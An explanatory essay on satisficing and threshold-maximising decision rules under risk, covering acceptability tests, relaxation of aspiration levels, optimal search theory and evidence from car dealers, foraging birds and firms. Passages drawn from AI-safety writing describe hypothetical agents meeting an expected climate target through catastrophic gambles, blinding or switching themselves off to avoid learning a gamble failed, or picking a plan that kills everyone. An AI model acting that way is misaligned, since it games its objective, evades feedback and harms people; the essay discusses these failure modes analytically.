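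Gambling also requires that the threshold can't be reached without risk. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) works through a one-period case in which an investor can at most double its money, with an even chance that the market rises or falls. If it already has the target amount, it can succeed for certain by taking no risk. If it has at least half the target but not all of it, it can bet just enough to reach the target with probability 1/2. If it has less than half, no portfolio can reach the target, so all are equally good, including those that could lose everything.

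Whether a threshold is within safe reach can depend on the deadline. An agent that has 95 and needs 100 today has to gamble. If it can wait a year and a bank pays 6 per cent interest, it can leave the money there and have 100.70. A threshold maximiser with a safe 100 would turn down even a 0.99 chance of a million if the other outcome was 99.

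## Does a search that stops at the first acceptable option also gamble?

Whether the search gambles depends on how it tests acceptability. Adding a fourth option to KEEP, GAMBLE and LONG SHOT shows which options each test accepts. The new option, SAFE, pays 100 for certain.

A threshold maximiser now chooses SAFE, because SAFE is certain to reach 100 and no lottery can do better than that. SAFE also passes all three acceptability tests, so a search satisficer that keeps looking will find something acceptable, but it may stop at another acceptable option before it reaches SAFE.

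### The guarantee test

KEEP, GAMBLE and LONG SHOT can all pay less than 100, so a search satisficer that uses the guarantee test rejects them and takes SAFE, whatever order the four options appear in. It never knowingly accepts a lottery that might pay less than 100, but it may accept one whose worst prize is good enough, such as an even chance of 100 or 1,000.

Under this test, an option also fails if the decision-maker knows too little about it. Simon considered the extreme case in which the decision-maker cannot at first rule out any outcome for any option. Every option then fails, and an option can pass only after the decision-maker has learned enough to rule out all its unsatisfactory outcomes. The other two tests use probabilities, so an optimistic guess can be enough for a poor option to pass.

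This caution can be expensive. The guarantee test rejects an option that pays a million with probability 0.999 and otherwise 99.

### The mean test

SAFE has a mean of 100 and LONG SHOT a mean of 200, so both pass the mean test and the search satisficer takes whichever comes up first. If the order is random, it takes LONG SHOT half the time and ends up with nothing 40 per cent of the time. A threshold maximiser with the same four options always gets 100, so in this case the stopping rule is riskier.

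The mean test does take losses into account. LONG SHOT would fail if its losing outcome were worse than −125, because 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 125 = 100. But a large enough prize can make up for any loss. With a losing outcome of −1,000,000, LONG SHOT would pass if its prize were 4,000,500.

*Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a forum post about AI systems that aim for a target instead of a maximum, gives a more alarming example. An AI system is given the task of returning the climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by the expected global mean temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that would put the expected temperature exactly on target. The post rejects this way of meeting a target and develops an algorithm that can choose more moderate actions.

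An upper limit on the mean doesn't solve the problem either. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes an agent that keeps its expected utility between two bounds. With bounds of 100 and 150, this agent would reject LONG SHOT, but it would accept a 0.2 chance of 600, which has a mean of 120. It would also reject a certain 200.

### Armstrong's satisficer

The best-known version of the mean test in AI safety is Armstrong's. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. Armstrong distinguishes this from an agent content with a certain level of utility, which he regards as just a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

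Armstrong put the limit on the expectation because an agent that maximises a payoff capped at nine paperclips can always gain a little by counting them again, as there is always some chance that it has miscounted. His satisficer can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of ten, without recounting them or making more.

A reader replied that this agent in effect has the payoff min(E[X], 9), where X is the number of paperclips and E[X] its expected value. The reader thought E[min(X, 9)] was a more intuitive choice. The first formula caps the expectation, and the second takes the expectation of a capped payoff. For the gamble with a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, they give

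min(E[X], 9) = min(10, 9) = 9,

E[min(X, 9)] = 10^-100 × 9 = 9 × 10^-100.

Nine certain paperclips score 9 whether the cap applies to the expectation or to each payoff. An agent that caps the expectation is therefore indifferent between the gamble and the certain nine, while an agent that maximises the expected capped payoff rejects the gamble.

Readers also disagreed about a choice between 20 certain paperclips and a 90 per cent chance of an astronomically large number. One thought a satisficer would definitely prefer the certain 20, because the gamble might fail to satisfy it. The reply was that both options put the expected number of paperclips above nine, which satisfies the agent before it knows how the gamble turns out. Requiring the expectation to stay above nine afterwards would create a new problem, because the agent could meet the requirement by blinding itself or switching itself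 off so that it never learned the gamble had failed.

A search satisficer can accept a long shot without preferring it to a certain payoff. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, for any certain payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, it ranks a gamble with that probability of winning some finite prize above the certain payoff. Someone who maximises an expected payoff with no upper limit is reckless. A search satisficer with a mean test is not, because it never ranks the gamble above the certain payoff. But it will take the gamble if the gamble comes up first and passes the test, and for any probability p of winning, a prize of 9/p is enough to pass a test set at nine.

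One remedy is to cap the utility of any prize. In *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, utility lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 1/2. An option with less than an even chance of yielding any utility can't pass, because its expected utility is below 1/2.

A search satisficer can get the same protection, and keep the advantage Armstrong wanted, by applying the mean test to a capped payoff. Suppose it counts at most ten paperclips and requires a mean of nine. An option with a 0.9 chance of yielding ten paperclips passes, so the satisficer can stop without recounting. The extreme gamble has a capped mean of only 10^-99 and fails. The gap between the cap and the required mean determines how much risk the test allows. If the required mean were also ten, only options certain to yield at least ten would pass, making this the same as the guarantee test.

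### The success-probability test

With a required probability of 0.9, only SAFE passes among the four options. But an added option that yields 100 with probability 0.92 and −1,000,000 otherwise would also pass, although its mean is −79,908. A search satisficer that comes to it before SAFE will take it.

A threshold maximiser would choose SAFE because it has a higher chance of reaching 100. But neither agent considers how bad failure would be, so the threshold maximiser will choose a far more dangerous option if its odds of reaching 100 are slightly better. Suppose option A reaches 100 with probability 0.92 and otherwise yields 95, while option B reaches 100 with probability 0.93 and otherwise yields −1,000,000. The threshold maximiser takes B, whereas the search satisficer accepts A if it finds A first.

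The obvious fix is to limit the probability of disasters separately. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) shows how to write a goal requiring each desirable event to have probability at least α and each undesirable event to have probability at most β. A search satisficer could require a 0.9 chance of reaching 100 and no more than a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000 or more. The option with the 0.08 chance of −1,000,000 would then fail, but this method works only for disasters that someone has thought to include.

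The mean test on a capped payoff handles large losses without a list. With a cap of 100 and a required mean of 90, an option that otherwise pays 100 can have at most a 1 in 10 chance of paying nothing. If the bad outcome is −1,000,000 instead of nothing, the highest acceptable chance is about 1 in 100,000.

### Choosing among the options that pass

The stopping rule has no preference among options that pass. It neither seeks nor avoids risk beyond what its acceptability test screens out.

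A comment on Armstrong's 2015 post *Defining a limited satisficer* describes a search satisficer in terms of a function that scores each option, a threshold for the score, and the order in which the options come up. Those three things completely determine the choice. If the score and the threshold don't distinguish a safe option from a risky one, the choice between them depends only on the order.

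*The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) studies this dependence on order in shops, where buyers may approach a shelf from either end. If SAFE and LONG SHOT were at opposite ends, two buyers with the same mean test could choose different products.

When the order is random, each passing option is equally likely to come up first. So if nine of ten passing options are risky, the search satisficer takes a risky one nine times in ten, even though it has no preference for risk. Another reader of Armstrong's 2015 post worried that an agent satisfied with a plan to make ten paperclips might choose a slightly different plan that also kills everyone, because it would go with "whatever showed up first".

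This makes it hard to accept general statements about satisficing and safety. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), which is about learning from repeated choices between uncertain rewards, says that satisficing "allows for less risky decision making" than maximising. With the four original options, satisficing does allow this but doesn't require it. An expected-payoff maximiser has to take LONG SHOT, while a search satisficer with the mean test may take either SAFE or LONG SHOT.

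The same paper distinguishes between being satisfied with an option's mean reward and being satisfied with the observed reward. LONG SHOT always meets the first standard but meets the second only one time in five. Anyone who claims that satisficing is less risky needs to specify which standard they mean.

### How a demanding test forces risk

A search satisficer also has to gamble if only gambles pass her acceptability test. The gambler who has 20 units, needs 40 and bets on red at roulette has a 0.108, 0.396, 0.448 or 0.474 chance of success with stakes of 1, 5, 10 or 20 respectively. If she requires a success probability of at least 0.45, only the stake of 20 passes, which is bold play. She ends up with the strategy a threshold maximiser would choose, even though she wasn't looking for the best one.

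If she requires only 0.35, stakes of 5 and 10 pass as well. This gives her more options but doesn't make her safer. All four strategies end with either 40 units or nothing, and settling for stakes of 5 raises her chance of ruin from 0.526 to 0.604. The safe choice is to keep the 20 units, but any requirement above zero rules that out.

In other cases, a higher required probability forces the agent to risk a larger loss. The agent that has 95, needs 100 and can make any fair bet is again an example. If a loss would leave it with L, its chance of winning is (95 − L)/(100 − L), so to win with a probability of at least r, it must accept an L of at most (95 − 100r)/(1 − r).

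| Required chance of reaching 100 | Most the agent can have left after losing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −400 |

Here, raising the requirement from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent more careful would instead force it to risk going 400 into debt. A low requirement doesn't protect it from a large bet either. At 0.5, the agent can stop at a bet that could leave it with 90, but it will also accept the bet that could leave it with −400 if that one comes up first. The mean test rejects all these bets, because a fair bet from 95 has a mean of 95.

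If SAFE is available, however, raising the required probability makes the agent safer. Once the requirement exceeds the chance offered by every lottery, only SAFE can pass. Raising the aspiration level instead would force the agent to gamble. If the level rises from 100 to 150, SAFE fails the mean test and LONG SHOT is the only option left.

As a test becomes stricter, the search satisficer behaves more like a maximiser of some kind. The strictest mean test that any option can pass leaves only the option with the highest mean. The strictest success-probability test leaves the threshold maximiser's choice. Raising the aspiration level in the guarantee test as far as possible leaves the option with the best worst outcome, as in Simon's Rule A. Setting a test exactly at its limit requires knowing the best figure available, which normally means comparing the options. But a designer could set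 a test close to the limit without knowing the limit, as the gambler does when she requires 0.45.

### Turning down a safe 95

These results suggest that search satisficers, like threshold maximisers, can have the gambling problem. Suppose the list contains only KEEP and LONG SHOT, and the aspiration level is 100. A search satisficer using the mean test rejects KEEP, a certain 95, and accepts LONG SHOT, which has an 80 per cent chance of paying nothing. Using the success-probability test at 0.9, it would reject KEEP for the option that pays 100 with probability 0.92 and −1,000,000 otherwise, so it has the full gambling problem, including indifference to how bad the losing outcome is.

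The view is correct for the guarantee test. A search satisficer that uses this test also rejects KEEP, but never to accept a lottery that might fall short of the threshold.

The view is also partly right about the other two tests. A threshold maximiser would give up KEEP for even a 0.001 chance of reaching 100, whereas a search satisficer that requires a 0.9 chance would refuse. The threshold maximiser would also risk a larger loss for slightly better odds, which a search satisficer has no reason to do once it has found an acceptable option.

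The success-probability test has the gambling problem because it relies on the step payoff and so, like the threshold maximiser, ignores the size of a loss. The mean test doesn't use a step payoff, but it is still pass-or-fail, so an option with a mean of 95 fails just as completely as one with a mean of 0. An option with a mean of 100 passes however widely its outcomes vary. KEEP fails all three tests because it is 5 short. The tests differ in whether an option has to reach 100 in its worst outcome, on average, or just often enough.

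## What happens when no acceptable option is found?

A threshold maximiser can always choose an option. If none is certain to reach 100, it takes the one most likely to, even if the chance is 0.001. When every option fails, a search satisficer needs a rule for what to relax before it can choose. Some of these rules lead it to a safe option that falls just short of the threshold, and one turns it into a threshold maximiser.

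### Ways to carry on

With the aspiration level at 100 and the required probability at 0.9, KEEP, GAMBLE and LONG SHOT all fail the success-probability test. The search satisficer could then do any of the following:

- It could lower the aspiration level. At 95, KEEP passes, while GAMBLE and LONG SHOT still have chances of only 0.3 and 0.2.
- It could accept a lower chance of success. At 0.3, GAMBLE passes and the other two still fail.
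- It could widen the set of options it considers, and might find SAFE, which pays 100 for certain.
- It could leave its standards alone and wait for new options to turn up, which may take for ever.
- It could take the best option so far, once it has decided what "best" means. KEEP has the best worst outcome, GAMBLE the best chance of reaching 100, and LONG SHOT the best mean.

Lowering the aspiration level and lowering the required probability both relax the standard for an acceptable option, but the first leads to a safe 95 and the second to a 70 per cent chance of nothing.

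The agent could also give up, which leaves it with 95 if KEEP is what it already has. So it matters whether KEEP, the safe near-miss, is one of the options being tested or what the agent falls back on when the search fails.

An agent that lowers both its aspiration level and its required probability has to decide how fast to lower each one. Suppose the aspiration level drops by 1 after every failed round. If the required probability drops by 0.1 each time, KEEP passes after five rounds, with an aspiration level of 95 and a required probability of 0.4. If the required probability drops by 0.2 instead, GAMBLE passes after three rounds, at 97 and 0.3.

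The economist Reinhard Selten studied a similar problem in which a person has separate aspiration levels for things that don't trade off easily, such as the salary and prestige of a job. In his model, as Artinger and colleagues describe it, the person changes some of the levels after looking at each option, and a ranking of the attributes determines which ones. If an agent treated payoff and probability this way, whether it gambled would depend on which level it ranked as more important to keep.

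### Falling aspirations and persistence

Simon's two remedies for a failed search were to lower the aspiration level and to consider more options. He thought that when satisfactory options are easy to find, people instead raise their aspiration level and consider fewer options. He called this a "vague principle" and allowed that upward and downward adjustments might differ.

He had in mind a series of choices, with the level changing from one to the next. Lowering the level would tend to ensure that an option eventually passed. Raising it as well as lowering it would also tend to produce "near-uniqueness", his term for having few satisfactory options at any one time. Satisficing comes closer to optimising when fewer options pass.

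In the published paper, only the level can be lowered, because Rule D, the paper's version of the guarantee test, has no required probability to relax. When applied to the three options, Rule D rejects all of them until the level falls to 95, and then it accepts KEEP.

A persistent agent, in Simon's sense, mainly widens the set of options, so it is more likely to find SAFE. But under the success-probability test, it may first find the option that pays 100 with probability 0.92 and −1,000,000 otherwise, which passes without any relaxation. Simon didn't claim that persistence is more rational than lowering the level. To do so, he would have had to measure payoffs and the cost of finding options on the same scale, and he thought decision-makers generally don't know those costs.

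Some evidence on what people relax comes from a laboratory market with two sellers, described in *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011). Participants stated the profit they aspired to. If they couldn't reach it, given what they expected the other seller to do, they had to change their sales, their expectations or their aspiration. Most participants were satisficers, and they tended to adjust the aspiration and leave their sales almost unchanged, so in Simon's terms they weren't very persistent.

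### What lowering a standard in small steps amounts to

A search satisficer that lowers its standard a little at a time ends up close to maximising whatever it tests. Let s(a) be option a's score on the test, such as its chance of reaching 100, and let M be the highest score on the list. Suppose the standard starts above M, so no option passes at first. Each time the agent checks the whole list without success, it lowers the standard by d and searches again, stopping as soon as an option passes.

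Suppose it takes option a when the standard is c. Option a passed, so s(a) ≥ c. On the previous pass the standard was c + d and every option failed, including the best one, so M < c + d. Putting these together,

s(a) ≥ c > M − d.

The option it takes therefore scores within d of the maximum. If d is no larger than the gap between the two highest scores, it takes the highest-scoring option.

The agent never compares two options and doesn't need to know M. With the three options and steps of 0.1, it makes seven passes, lowering the required probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and takes GAMBLE on the last pass. GAMBLE's chance of success is 0.1 higher than LONG SHOT's, so steps of 0.1 are small enough to separate them.

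The table shows what an agent ends up maximising if it takes small steps and starts from a standard that no option meets. For the mean test, the starting standard has to be above 200.

| Test | What the agent lowers | What it ends up maximising | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-probability test, level fixed at 100 | Required probability | Chance of reaching 100 | GAMBLE |
| Success-probability test, probability fixed at 0.9 | Aspiration level | Payoff it has at least a 0.9 chance of reaching | KEEP |
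| Guarantee test | Aspiration level | Worst possible payoff | KEEP |
| Mean test | Aspiration level | Expected payoff | LONG SHOT |

Lowering the required probability until an option passes reproduces the threshold maximiser's choices, including its preference for bold play. Suppose the roulette gambler with 20 units and a goal of 40 first requires a 0.9 chance of success and lowers this requirement by 0.02 at a time. No stake passes until the requirement reaches 0.46, and then only a stake of all 20 units does.

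Larger steps weaken this result but don't help KEEP. If the required probability falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and then to 0.2, GAMBLE and LONG SHOT both pass and the agent takes whichever comes first. KEEP has no chance of reaching 100, so it can't pass until the required probability falls to zero.

Lowering the aspiration level leads to KEEP in two rows of the table, but it is reliably safe only under the guarantee test. Suppose a fourth option yields 96 with probability 0.9 and −1,000,000 otherwise. If the required probability is fixed at 0.9, this option passes when the level reaches 96, just before KEEP would. Under the guarantee test, it would pass only if the level fell to −1,000,000.

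If the agent relaxes the guarantee test by lowering its level until some option is certain to meet it, it follows Simon's Rule A, the maximin rule, which has the opposite fault of being too cautious. Given a choice between a certain 1 and a 0.99 chance of a million with nothing otherwise, the agent would lower its level to 1 and take the first option.

### When the proof fails

The proof assumes that the agent can go back to an option it has already rejected, which a house seller often can't do. Suppose the seller's acceptance price starts at $15,000 and falls by $500 after each refusal, and the offers are $14,800, $14,300 and $14,100. The seller refuses the first offer, lowers the price to $14,500, refuses the second, lowers the price to $14,000, and accepts the third. The accepted offer is $700 below the best one, which is more than the $500 step.

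The agent must also test the whole list before it lowers the standard. If it lowers the standard after seeing only part of the list, but can return to earlier options, the proof guarantees only that its choice is within d of the best option seen so far. There could be a much better option further down the list.

The list of options may change too. If SAFE appears while the required probability is still above 0.3, the agent takes it instead of GAMBLE. If SAFE appears a day after the agent has taken GAMBLE, the agent misses it because the search has already ended.

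A designer can also set a floor on the required probability. If the floor is 0.5, GAMBLE never passes, and the agent has to wait, widen its search, lower the aspiration level or give up. Learning algorithms also need a rule for what to do when no available action can reach their target.

### Car dealers who cut their prices

Simon thought that a house seller without good information about future offers would start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers, and adjust the price gradually. Used-car dealers seem to do something similar, with the asking price as the aspiration level and the buyers as the options. Over 15 months, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Adaptive Heuristic Pricing*, tracked the prices of 16,356 cars of two BMW models, offered by 628 dealers on a German website, from the first day of each listing to the last.

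About half the dealers (51 per cent) cut the price at fixed intervals, 24 days on average, until the car sold. Another 27 per cent also made repeated cuts but waited longest before the first, holding the initial price for 47 days, the next for 40 and the one after that for 37.

*How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market* (Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2025), a later account of the same data, reports that the average cut was 3.4 per cent and that 97 per cent of price changes were cuts. It also reports that 97 per cent of dealers use an aspiration-level rule, but this includes 117 dealers who never changed a price. Those dealers may have had an aspiration level, but there is no evidence that they relaxed it. The groups that did cut prices made up 78 per cent of dealers and offered 95 per cent of the cars.

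The price cuts also explain why, for 14 per cent of cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. The prices differ if one car has been on sale for longer and has already had its price cut.

Interviews with 55 dealers support this account. Of these, 88 per cent said they considered a price change after a fixed interval. But 70 per cent said they checked online platforms or market surveys before deciding how much to change the price. This means that many of them don't lower their standard by a fixed step.

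Artinger and Gigerenzer compare this method with a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. Such an auction can do well for the seller because, by the proof, the price ends within one step of the most anyone would pay if the bidders stay in the room and accept as soon as they can afford to. A car dealer's customers come and go, so a dealer can't count on the same result.

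Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers nevertheless made an average profit of 18 per cent per car, against 7 per cent if they had used the randomised prices of a standard economic model. This comparison doesn't show whether the dealers could have made more than 18 per cent. The evidence that dealers adapt to local conditions is also limited. Each extra competitor in the region shortened the time between price changes by about 3 per cent, but the local market measures together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in those times.

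The study is good evidence that sellers search with a falling aspiration level. It has little bearing on the gambling problem, because a buyer's offer is a known sum and the dealers weren't choosing between a safe sale and a risky one.

### Hungry birds

Research on foraging animals tests the threshold objective more directly. In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, preferred a fixed number of seeds to a variable number with the same mean when they could expect to eat enough for the day. They switched to the riskier, variable option when they couldn't.

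Stephens gave a mathematical explanation in 1981, which Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out and revise. A small bird in winter needs energy reserves above R at dusk to survive the night. If its reserves are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its chance of survival is

1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ).

Stephens's bird is a threshold maximiser, because his model counts survival as success and treats all shortfalls alike. Suppose the bird needs 100 units of food (R) and expects to get 95 (μ). Increasing the standard deviation (σ) from 5 to 20 raises its chance of survival from 0.16 to 0.40. If μ is 105, the same increase lowers the chance from 0.84 to 0.60. This gives the energy budget rule, under which an animal should avoid risk when it expects to get enough food and seek risk when it doesn't.

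Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, ran 84 experiments with four birds. In each one, a bird made 24 training visits and then 25 free choices between two dishes. One dish always held the same number of seeds, while the other held one of two equally likely numbers whose mean equaled that fixed number. When the birds were getting more than enough food, they preferred the fixed dish in 26 of 34 experiments. When they were getting too little, they preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20. When intake and needs were about equal, they showed no preference in 16 of 30.

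These results match the rule, but the birds couldn't have improved their chances by gambling. A bird on the short ration needed 602 more seeds that day, but at 60 an hour it would get only 270 in the four and a half hours left. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories* that in Caraco's early experiments the wait after each reward was proportional to its size. This kept a bird's rate of intake the same whichever dish it chose. The birds may have been following a habit that helps in the wild, but they weren't responding to their actual odds of getting enough food.

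The procedure also made the waiting times vary along with the number of seeds, and animals almost always prefer a variable wait to a fixed one. Caraco and colleagues dealt with this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos still preferred the variable dish at 1°C and the fixed dish at 19°C.

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of animals choosing between fixed and variable food or water. In 24 of them, the experimenters changed how well supplied the animals were, and 19 of those varied the amount on offer. Fourteen found some shift towards risk when supplies were short, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. They suspect the true share of experiments showing these shifts is lower, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

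Lim and colleagues reply that the rule should hold strongly only near the threshold. With R at 100 and σ at 5, a gamble gives a bird a 0.16 chance of survival if μ is 95, but almost none if μ is 80. A bird that far short has little to gain by gambling, so natural selection would hardly favour either choice. They also note that the negative results tend to come from larger species, which can survive a hungry night, so their chance of survival doesn't rise sharply at a day's food requirement.

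This explains some of the failures, but it makes the rule harder to test, because any preference is compatible with the rule when the animal is far from the threshold. It also fits awkwardly with Caraco's 1981 results, in which underfed birds very strongly preferred the variable dish even though they were on course for less than half the seeds they still needed.

More recent results are still mixed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in patches with steady ones when the journey between patches was short. When the journey was long, which made food harder to get, they treated the two kinds of patch alike. They tolerated more risk in the poorer setting but didn't seek it.

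Even the studies that support the rule don't show satisficing search. The juncos had two fixed options and sampled both before choosing. They couldn't look for a third dish or reduce what they needed. Caraco acknowledges that an animal in a poor environment might do better to cut its energy needs, if it can, and go on avoiding risk. This would be like lowering the aspiration level from 100 to 95, except that the bird would have to change what its body requires, not just decide to accept less.

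### Managers below target

In Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a firm that misses a target searches for a solution and takes the first satisfactory one. Artinger and colleagues report that, in this theory, a firm's aspiration level depends on its earlier levels, its own recent performance and the performance of other firms.

Failure therefore doesn't always lower the level. Suppose a firm sets its next target by adding 50 per cent of its old target, 30 per cent of its own result and 20 per cent of its rivals' average result. If the target was 100 and the firm and its rivals all made 95, the new target is 97.5. If the rivals instead averaged 110, the new target is 100.5, so the firm is further from a satisfactory result than before. If its safe projects still pay 95, perhaps only a risky one can now meet the target.

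In a study from the 1980s, March and Zur Shapira reported that managers considered risk-taking more justified when they were failing to meet a target than when the target was secure. This resembles the gambling problem, but the managers also felt strongly that they shouldn't put the firm's survival at risk. A threshold maximiser whose only goal was the target would risk the firm's survival if that improved the chance of reaching it.

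A firm below target may take extra risk without trying to maximise its chance of success. It may have tried its familiar options first, found none good enough, and moved on to less familiar ones that happen to be riskier. It could then choose the same project as a firm that had compared every option for its chance of reaching the target.

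## Is a stopping rule just optimisation with search costs counted in?

When searching is costly, taking the first acceptable option can be the best policy. A searcher who weighs the cost of another look against the likely gain often ends up with a fixed level and stops at the first option that reaches it. On this view, a search satisficer is a maximiser, and seems not to be one only when an observer leaves out the search costs.

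If a stopping rule is just optimisation with search costs counted in, the aspiration level may itself be set by an optimisation. That optimisation could favour risky options, as a threshold maximiser does, depending on what the searcher is maximising.

### Simon's house seller

Simon made an early version of this case himself, in the appendix to his 1955 paper. In his example, someone selling a house sets an acceptance price each day, takes the highest offer above it, and waits until the next day if there is no such offer. Simon assumed that the seller knows the probability distribution of each day's highest offer, and worked out which acceptance prices would maximise the expected sale price.

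On any day, the best acceptance price equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller sets all later acceptance prices optimally. If the seller set it lower, they would accept some offers worth less than waiting, and if they set it higher, they would refuse some worth more.

Simon finds the prices by working backwards from a last day on which the house is certain to sell. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. On the third day the seller accepts any offer and can expect 50 on average, so the second day's price should be 50. Half of all offers exceed 50, and these average 75, so the expected sale price with two days left is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, which is the best price for the first day.

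The acceptance price falls from 62.5 to 50 to 0, but the seller could have calculated all three prices before the first offer arrived. A falling aspiration level can therefore be part of an optimal plan, as well as a response to failure.

### Reservation values

If offers never run out and every look costs the same amount, c, the best level stays constant. This level is the reservation value, r. To find it, suppose that the searcher's best offer so far is r and that one more look would produce an offer of X. If X is above r, the searcher gains X − r. Otherwise it keeps r and gains nothing. The expected gain shrinks as r rises, so there is one level at which it just covers the cost:

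c = E[max(X − r, 0)].

Suppose offers are uniform on 0 to 100 and each look costs 2. An offer beats r with probability (100 − r)/100, and offers that beat r exceed it by (100 − r)/2 on average, so the expected gain from another look is (100 − r)²/200. Setting this equal to 2 gives (100 − r)² = 400, so r is 80. The searcher needs five looks on average, which cost 10, and accepts an average offer of 90. The average net return is therefore 80, which equals r, as in Simon's result.

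If offers are uniform on 40 to 60, the mean is still 50, but the expected gain is (60 − r)²/40 and r is only about 51. A wider spread raises the standard because the searcher can turn down low offers and wait for a high one. This is true even of a risk-neutral searcher, which would value both distributions at 50 if it had to accept an offer unseen.

While it is searching, a searcher with a level of 80 does exactly what a search satisficer does, and no other policy would give it a higher expected payoff, net of costs.

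Unlike an arbitrary level, an optimal level ends a search when looking further isn't worthwhile. An optimising searcher that already has 95, and can keep it while looking, continues only if it expects the gain from another look to exceed the search cost. A search satisficer whose level is set at 100 for reasons other than optimality rejects the 95 even if it is unlikely to find anything better.

### Weitzman's boxes

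The reservation value also works when the options differ. Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* describes a searcher, Pandora, who has several closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and its own distribution of prizes. She can open them in any order, and when she stops she keeps the best prize she has found.

Weitzman proves that a searcher should calculate a reservation value for each box separately and next open the closed box with the highest reservation value. She should stop once her best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

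Suppose there are two boxes, each costing 5 to open. One holds 50 for certain, so its reservation value solves 50 − r = 5 and is 45. The other holds 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, the same lottery as GAMBLE. Its reservation value solves 0.3 × (100 − r) = 5 and is about 83. Pandora should therefore open the risky box first, although its mean prize is only 30. The expected net payoffs of the two orders are:

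- Risky box first: −5 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (50 − 5) = 56.5.
- Certain box first: −5 − 5 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 55.

If she opens the boxes in the other order, she still opens the second one, because 50 is below 83. Starting with the risky box is better because she can stop if it holds 100, which saves her a fee of 5 three times in ten.

Weitzman's example is a research department that needs only one of two new technologies. Alpha would save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and would cost more and take longer to develop. If the department could develop only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But since it can try both, it does slightly better by starting with omega, which is worth 56.3, than by starting with alpha, which is worth 55.9.

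The rule also makes the standard for stopping fall as the search goes on. Pandora would need a prize above 83 to stop while the risky box was closed, but only one above 45 once she had opened it. The standard falls because she opens the most promising boxes first, even if her ambitions stay the same.

### Inspecting a risk and committing to it

The reservation value of a box doesn't depend on how bad its worst prizes are. If the risky box held −1,000,000 instead of 0 when it failed, its reservation value would still be 83. A threshold maximiser also ignores the size of a loss, but this is harmless for Pandora because she doesn't have to keep what she finds in a box. If she found the −1,000,000, she would take the 50 from the other box.

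The difference shows when an agent already has KEEP's 95 and can inspect the other lotteries for 5 each. GAMBLE's reservation value of 83 is below 95, so inspecting it isn't worth the fee. LONG SHOT's is 1,000 − 5/0.2 = 975, so the agent inspects it. The agent takes LONG SHOT if it turns out to pay 1,000 and otherwise keeps the 95, which gives an expected payoff of 271 after the fee. An agent that had to choose LONG SHOT before learning the result would expect only 200.

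Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a closed box without opening it. This saves the fee but gives up the chance to find out that the contents are poor. Both the best order and the best stopping rule can then differ from Weitzman's. For example, if inspecting LONG SHOT cost 100, the agent with KEEP would expect −100 + 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 95 = 176 from inspecting it and 200 from taking it unseen, so it would take LONG SHOT unseen and give up a safe 95.

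So optimal search can lead an agent to make a dangerous commitment when search costs are high. But the agent commits only when the odds are good enough on average, and would never give up KEEP for GAMBLE.

Weitzman's equation allows for a chance that opening a box causes an accident that ends the search and wipes out all rewards. If the risky box had a 20 per cent chance of this, its reservation value would fall from 83 to about 43. Pandora would then open the certain box first and stop there. Weitzman's rule assumes that she isn't averse to risk and has no deadline. Risk aversion or a deadline would push the best policy towards safer boxes.

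### A stopping rule that serves a threshold

The searchers so far have all maximised an expected payoff. A stopping rule can also maximise the chance of reaching a threshold, as in the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can rank each one only against those already seen, and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. In the classic version, the employer succeeds only by hiring the best candidate. With many candidates, the best policy is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent and then hire the first who is better than everyone before. This policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.37.

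Brera and Fu (2023), in *The satisficing secretary problem*, count any of the top d candidates as an equal success and everyone else as an equal failure. This is a step payoff, with the threshold at rank d. Their employer lowers the standard in stages. With 100 candidates and d equal to 2, the best policy of this kind is as follows:

- Reject the first 34 candidates.
- From the 35th to the 66th, accept anyone who is the best so far.
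- From the 67th on, accept anyone who is the best or second best so far.

The employer succeeds with probability 0.58. During the interviews, the employer is a search satisficer with a relaxation rule, but the rule as a whole maximises the chance of reaching a threshold.

It also has the gambling problem. Suppose the 99th candidate is the third best so far. This person is certain to finish third or fourth out of 100, so the employer rejects them for not being in the top two. The last candidate has a 2 per cent chance of being in the top two, and otherwise the employer hires nobody.

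The points at which the standard drops are chosen beforehand by comparing possible combinations of them, so the employer never compares all the candidates. For 100 candidates and d equal to 6, Brera and Fu count more than a billion possible combinations. They therefore also use simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts worse ones less often as it goes on. For d equal to 2, it put the drops at the 36th and 68th candidates instead of the 35th and 67th, which lowered the chance of success by only 0.000007.

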